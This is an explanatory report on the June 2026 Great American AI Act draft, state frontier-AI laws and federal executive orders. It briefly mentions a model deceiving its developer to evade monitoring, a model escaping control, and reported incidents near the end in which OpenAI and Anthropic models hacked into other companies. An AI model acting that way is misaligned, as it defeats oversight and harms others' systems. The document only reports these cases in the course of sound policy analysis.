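# The Great American AI Act discussion draft of June 2026

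## What the draft is and how federal law can override state law

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a proposed US federal law on artificial intelligence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would place federal safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models and, for three years, bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models. Obernolte's office listed four supporting members in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026): Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California.

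Lawmakers publish a discussion draft to collect comments before they formally introduce a bill, as Mitchell (2026) explained in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The draft has no legal force. A bill receives its number when a member introduces it, so the number is blank on the draft's first page, as are the committee and the statement of purpose. Trahan called the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer" in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She set no deadline for comments. In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which reworks the draft's part on frontier AI, the industry's term for the most advanced models.

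The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes the draft's four titles. Title I, on frontier AI governance, contains the duties on developers, a licensing system for outside auditors, whistleblower protection, the block on state laws, and stiffer penalties for fraud that uses AI. Title II, on the workforce, funds AI education, orders better labor statistics, and requires employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Title III extends a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats and offers grants to people who maintain widely used open-source software. Title IV covers research, test facilities, and international technical standards. Much of this material comes from earlier bills. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists twelve whose text the sponsors incorporated. The central exchange is in Title I,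 where the largest developers take on federal duties and the states temporarily lose the power to regulate model development.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Obernolte is a computer engineer and video game developer, according to Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*. In February 2024 the House's Republican and Democratic leaders appointed him to chair a new Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair and twelve seats for each party. The group's report that December contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to AAMC's *Bipartisan House Working Group Releases AI Report*. Obernolte called the recommendations "a giant to-do list for future Congresses" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress*, and the draft is partly his attempt to work through that list.

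Trahan worked as a chief of staff on Capitol Hill and then at a technology startup before her election, and she has sponsored several bills on social media transparency. She did not serve on the Task Force, although DLA Piper wrote that she did. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) listed Franklin but not Trahan as a member when the Task Force was created, and so did *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from the office of the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Both sponsors sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much technology legislation, but neither holds a leadership post there, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out. They could not put the draft on the committee's agenda by themselves.

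On the day of the release, the sponsors made their case in a Bloomberg Law op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, people's protection should not depend on where they live. They also argued that developers should not have to navigate dozens of different legal regimes. Only the second argument requires overriding state laws, since a national minimum that left states free to go further would satisfy the first. The sponsors acknowledged that many state efforts "reflect serious work". They named just three states that had acted on frontier AI (California, New York and Illinois), so the dozens of regimes were mostly a forecast, at least in that area.

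The sponsors also argued in the op-ed that rules for AI have to survive changes of administration because the technology will develop over decades. They said only a text written by both parties can do that. They also wanted the government to measure AI's effect on jobs before designing a response, and the United States to shape international standards before rival governments do.

Trahan's defense of the draft to Hendrix was more conditional. She said her negotiation with Obernolte had not begun with the override of state law, and "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." In her view, preemption without a meaningful standard is simply a moratorium on regulation. Among her supporters in the press release, Houchin warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make the country fall behind China. Franklin stressed transparency and continuity with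 the Task Force, and Peters called the draft an encouraging first step that would leave some problems unaddressed.

### Training compute

To burden only the largest developers, the draft covers models based on training compute, the total number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), a one followed by 26 zeros. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. These steps make up nearly all the work of training, in which a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, or weights.

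Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of AI models, gives the peak speed of a B200, a recent AI chip, as 2.25×10^15 operations per second. At that speed, one B200 would need about 1,400 years to reach the draft's threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand B200s running at 30 percent of peak would need nearly six months. The larger of the report's two main models took 4.6×10^23 operations to train, less than half a percent of the threshold.

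Lawmakers use training compute as a measure because they can know it early and because models trained with more compute tend to score better on capability tests. The research group Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for the second reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is objective and allows intervention before a dangerous model exists, whereas a capability test requires an existing model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26.

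The measure's main weakness is that it leaves out inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions. A developer can improve results by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that, with heavy inference, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold. The draft does count the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies after the original training run, which prevents one way of staying under the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends a measure that includes both training and inference, though regulators would lose some of the early warning, since the amount of inference depends on how people use a model after release.

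A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The draft limits this effect with revenue tests, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Changing the threshold would be slow, because a federal official may only send Congress recommendations on the definition of a frontier model. The draft does let the Secretary of Commerce write criteria for when a change to a model is significant enough to trigger new duties. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes a broader power to update key statutory definitions by rule. In the European Union, the Commission can revise the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval.

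Finally, outsiders have trouble checking the compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the European nor the earlier American regime had an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report. Epoch AI had to infer the figure for the model Claude 3 Opus from its test scores, and it marks that estimate as low-precision. The draft's auditors would have wide access to company records, but only at large companies that already count as frontier developers, so a company that wrongly placed itself below the threshold would have no such auditor.

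### Authorized and appropriated money

The draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, administer these duties. Congress normally funds such work in two steps. An authorization sets up or continues a program and permits spending on it, and an appropriation then provides the money. Appropriators treat the authorized sum as a maximum and can provide less, according to ProQuest's glossary of congressional terms.

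The draft authorizes $100 million for CAISI in each of fiscal years 2027, 2028 and 2029, but does not appropriate the money. Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* overstates this by reporting that the draft would "appropriate" it. Trahan's office called the annual figure an order of magnitude higher than CAISI's current appropriation of $15 million, but it is a little under seven times as much. Trahan acknowledged to Hendrix that she and Obernolte would still have to secure matching appropriations. The draft would also let CAISI charge fees to licensed auditors and large developers, up to the cost of its work, without a further vote.

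### Preemption

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. It is based on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" whatever state law provides. Preemption can be weaker or stronger. In the weaker form, federal law sets what lawyers call a floor, which states may go above but not below. *Fundamentals of Preemption* (ChangeLab Solutions, 2019) gives the example of the federal minimum wage, which is $7.25 an hour but lets states require more. In the stronger form, federal law also sets a ceiling. If Congress barred states from setting their own minimum wages, no state could require more than $7.25.

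On model development, the draft takes the second approach. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes the draft, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That fairly describes the rules on how companies build models, though the draft lets states regulate what happens once a model is in use. The draft blocks state laws on the development of any AI model, including models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, to which its own frontier duties don't apply.

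The arguments over preemption long predate AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) recounts that defenders point to the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value the chance for states to experiment, the closer accountability of state governments, and the role of state courts in compensating people whom federal rules fail to protect.

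Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing the override into a statute, or by implication. Courts find implied preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state rules, where a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or where a state law obstructs Congress's purpose. The draft relies on an express clause and pairs it with savings clauses, which list kinds of state law that survive. Even with savings clauses, courts can find implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules impliedly overrode certain state lawsuits that the statute's express clause did not cover. Judges have sometimes favored the states by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it made that purpose clear. But a 2016 Supreme Court decision suggested that this presumption does not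 apply to express clauses, and lower courts have since disagreed about it, so states could not count on a court to read the draft's express clause narrowly.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause would end the block on a set date unless Congress renewed it. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, the block would have expired in December 2029. Trahan described the sunset to Hendrix as a "forcing function". As a warning, she cited Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, which Congress passed without requiring itself to review the results.

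The section-by-section summary from Trahan's office mentions a sunset only for the block. In the draft itself, the transparency duties, the audits and CAISI's statutory basis also expire after three years, while the whistleblower protections have no end date. Unless Congress voted to extend the block or the expiring federal provisions, states would regain their power over model development just as most of the federal regime disappeared. The block would begin on enactment, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors, so those duties might operate for only two of the three years.

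## State AI laws and failed federal attempts to block them, 2024 to spring 2026

### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024, almost two years before the draft appeared, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, as well as modified versions in which another company had invested at least $10 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down their models. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov.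 Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to singling out models by their size and cost, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. But he rejected the view that California had no role in this area, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

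Newsom then turned to a group of experts, whose final report in 2025 emphasized transparency and reporting. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to match, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's earlier criticism of such thresholds. The duties on developers changed more. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the supervisory board, and it penalizes developers for failing to publish, report or keep their promises, whereas SB 1047 would have held them responsible for harm itself.

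The law, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model above the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control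 of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels the company treats as dangerous, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company before release. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

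Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

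The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. It took effect in January 2026. In his signing statement, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

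### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Like SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It required outside audits and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

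Little of this survived. Governors of New York can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes that amounted to a complete rewrite, and legislative leaders strengthened her version somewhat before she signed in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She said she wanted changes because the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1,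 2027.

The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions nearly word for word, and its framework covers the same ten subjects, but it has no whistleblower section. The amendments cut the penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. New York went further than California in other respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has occurred. Every two years, large developers must file a statement naming their main owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must also pay a share of the office's costs. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting duties, so New York's requirements could grow without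 another legislative vote.

### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The House vote was 110–0 and the Senate vote 52–5, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. Part of the technology industry lobbied hard against it, though according to NYU Stern, Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

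The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that left the Senate, has the same thresholds and framework as the California and New York laws. It also has New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties, and whistleblower protection like California's. Developers report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must begin filing yearly ownership statements, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later.

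The main addition is a yearly outside audit of large developers, also beginning in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may insist on precautions such as review on its own premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

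Illinois was the first state to enact such an audit requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Earlier bills had proposed one, including the original RAISE Act and an Illinois bill of February 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), which would have required a yearly audit by a "reputable third-party auditor". Illinois's SB 315 had just passed when the federal draft appeared, and IAPP treats the draft's audits as an expansion of the Illinois requirement.

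### What the draft shares with the state laws

Most of the federal draft's thresholds and basic duties were already in California's law, and its audit requirements follow those of Illinois.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Same |
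| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

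The daily penalty could add up to much more than any penalty in the state laws, since a month-long violation could cost about $30 million. IAPP overstated the contrast by describing the state figures as caps on a company's total liability. All three laws set a maximum for each violation, so the total for repeated violations can exceed that figure.

### The attempts in Congress in 2025

While states were writing these laws, Republican leaders in Washington tried to block them. They first proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending package. They were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. Because reconciliation is limited to budget matters, the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money.

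Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote. She had briefly negotiated a shorter version but dropped it over concerns that it would still stop states from protecting children and musicians. Broadband Breakfast credits the defeat to worker and consumer advocates, who argued that preemption would take away tools that states were already using. The moratorium also gave its opponents very little in return, since it would have suspended state rules for a decade without adding federal safety duties to replace them. The vote probably overstates the opposition, because some senators who favored preemption joined the majority once the provision was clearly lost.

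That autumn, House Republican leaders made a second attempt. With President Trump's encouragement, they looked for a way to attach preemption to the defense authorization bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it is an attractive place for proposals that might fail alone. But it needs support from both parties because most legislation takes 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and Democrats and some Republicans objected to including preemption. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise acknowledged that the provision would not be in the bill and said Republicans would look for another place for it.

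Obernolte and Trahan's draft responds to both failures with a shorter, narrower block and offers federal duties in exchange.

### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, within days of the second failure, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states and directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose part of their money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42.5 billion fund for extending internet service. The money at risk is the program's non-deployment funds, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025).

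The list was to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The second category could cover the frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure. The order also called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs.

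An order of this kind cannot override state law by itself, because the president has no general power to cancel state statutes, and Congress had just declined to do so. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* lists the remaining steps: the Commerce Department identifies a law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The legal research group LawAI expected the task force to argue that state laws conflict with existing federal regulations or violate the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine limiting state interference with interstate trade.

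Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026. Three other provisions of the order had a deadline of March 11, but more than a month later agencies had not completed or announced any of them, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). They included the Commerce Department's list, on which the funding threat depended.

The first court action challenged Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order had specifically mentioned, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, and the federal government moved to join the case on April 24. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome by race or sex but exempted some discrimination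 meant to promote diversity. That argument would not work against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 because they don't regulate bias.

After the federal government joined xAI's lawsuit, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against the company until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The state later repealed and rewrote the law so that existing civil rights statutes would set the standard, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reports. This is the closest the order has come to a success, but Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* notes that efforts to amend the law were already under way when xAI sued.

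The FTC published its proposed statement on July 1, almost four months late. It argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state laws and had not shown how obeying them could deceive consumers. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of preemption worried about free speech or doubted that the statement would have much effect.

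In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in another suit, which challenges Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) described the filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party. The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's earlier assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

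Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that the White House had given no indication of withholding any funds or taking a state to court. The government had not filed a case of its own by then, but it had joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Up to that point, the order had put pressure on one state's discrimination law and left the frontier laws in force.

### The argument over a "patchwork"

The Trump administration had already made the sponsors' argument about conflicting state regimes. Bondi's Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes Trump's warning about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be especially hard on start-ups. A letter to the Commerce Department, published by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, expresses the same concern as Houchin's about falling behind China.

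The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* makes a more specific case for uniformity. The center-right think tank argues that frontier development suits a single federal rule because it benefits from economies of scale and raises national security questions, while states have traditionally handled harm to consumers from finished products. This division is reasonable, but the paper includes no estimate of what the differences between state laws cost. Its main example of legal uncertainty also involves federal rather than state law. The White House used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and the company withdrew them for everyone. Overriding state laws would not have prevented that confusion, though a federal statute might have.

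The three state laws on frontier AI are much more alike than "patchwork" suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". A company can write one framework for all three states and meet every incident deadline by using the shortest. The warning about start-ups also applies poorly to these laws, because the heaviest duties and the main penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It applies better to broader laws such as Colorado's original one, which also covered companies that only use AI.

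Large developers will still have to file separate ownership statements in New York and Illinois, share the costs of both offices, and report the same incident to several authorities. These expenses look modest for companies of that size. The audit may cost more, but so far only one state requires it.

The states also left room for a federal standard. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state rule. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if it required comparable outside audits. These clauses could remove much of the duplication without preemption, but only after a state agency approved the federal rule.

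Supporters of preemption have a better argument about the future, when state laws may diverge. New York's office can add requirements, other states may write laws that follow no common template, and the first three states agreed partly because of political bargaining. New York matched California only after dropping its audits and most of its penalties, and within months Illinois had brought audits back. Defenders of state power can cite the same events as a benefit. If Congress had blocked the states in 2025, Illinois might never have passed the audit requirement that the federal draft builds on.

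In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). But such a framework could set minimum standards and leave state laws in place.

There is also little evidence that the state laws have made anyone safer. Only California's, SB 53, was in force in 2026. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that many large developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law's effect is hard to separate from what companies would have done anyway. The incident reports are confidential, and California's first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

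## The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI

On June 2, 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order assigns cyber defense tasks to federal agencies and sets up a voluntary process for AI developers to show the government their most capable models early.

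### The events behind the order

Trump began his second term by loosening federal AI policy. On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, he rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as he had promised during the campaign. His administration's view of frontier models changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful cybersecurity abilities and so posed a serious hacking risk. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June order to that announcement.

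By early May, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their first plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was working on a separate plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

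Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated a much stronger measure, under which the government would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted, according to the think tank CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. By late May, the version of the order ready for signature ruled out mandatory licensing, Tech Policy Press reported.

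Trump was due to sign that version on May 21 but called off the event. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, according to PBS. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The clearest change in the June text is that the government gets up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90. CSIS read the final order as an admission that the administration had to do something, however timid.

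### What the order requires and what it leaves voluntary

The order binds federal agencies, but participation is voluntary for AI developers. It applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their ability to carry out advanced cyber operations, with no compute threshold or further detail. Agencies must develop a classified process for testing models and use it to decide how capable a model must be to count. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

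Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. They can then choose "trusted partners" to get early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

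The order provides for a period of up to 30 days before a model's release to the trusted partners, which would normally precede its public release. News reports commonly described this as a 30-day review before release, but the order sets no waiting period before a public launch. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The order set two deadlines for agencies. By July 2, the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritize cyber defense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and make security tools available to states and to operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with industry, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities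 and the distribution of patches. The benchmarking process and the framework were due by August 1. The order also directed the attorney general, without a deadline, to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

These tasks depend on money Congress has already provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

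The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on frontier models. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the order does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST. CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, so the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on CAISI's work. A presidential memorandum of June 5 also directed the NSA and others to help industry protect data centers and advanced AI technology.

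### What a president can require without a statute

A president can direct federal agencies, set terms for what the government buys, and use powers that Congress has already granted, but he cannot create a new duty for private companies by order alone. The best-known precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Just Security, a legal publication, applied the same principle to Trump's order, arguing that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit for AI models unless it rested on an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new act of Congress.

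Existing statutes can still give a president substantial power. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one to impose export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models (Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5). The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI in practice.

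On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, after telling the government who was taking part. The company said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also told Semafor that the administration's plans amounted to de facto licensing. The export controls were compulsory. The evidence that OpenAI complied out of fear of similar treatment is weaker and rests mostly on the timing. But OpenAI did hold back a finished product for nearly two weeks at the government's request, more than a month before the voluntary framework existed.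 The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly that the administration acted without published standards or clear limits, and it wants Congress to provide for disclosure and judicial review.

A statute could do this, and it could also impose duties on companies that do not want to cooperate. Trahan gave another reason for legislation in August while promoting the FRONTIER Act, saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026). The draft was probably not a response to the order, since its sponsors released the long text just two days later and described it as the product of continuing bipartisan talks.

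### The framework and the September accord

On August 3 the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not reveal its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented the framework to invited companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not let anyone scan or photograph the document.

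Public information comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would take part, with no single office in charge. The government encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form instead of early versions.

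The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks, because a developer cannot take back an open model after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding such models.

Because the framework is secret, companies that did not attend the briefings may know too little about the voluntary scheme to join it, people in the industry told Semafor. The secrecy also leaves outsiders with no good way to judge how well the reviews work. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the decision to withhold the framework was "baffling." The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it among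 the unknowns.

The final framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before their release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework omits this even though OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models.

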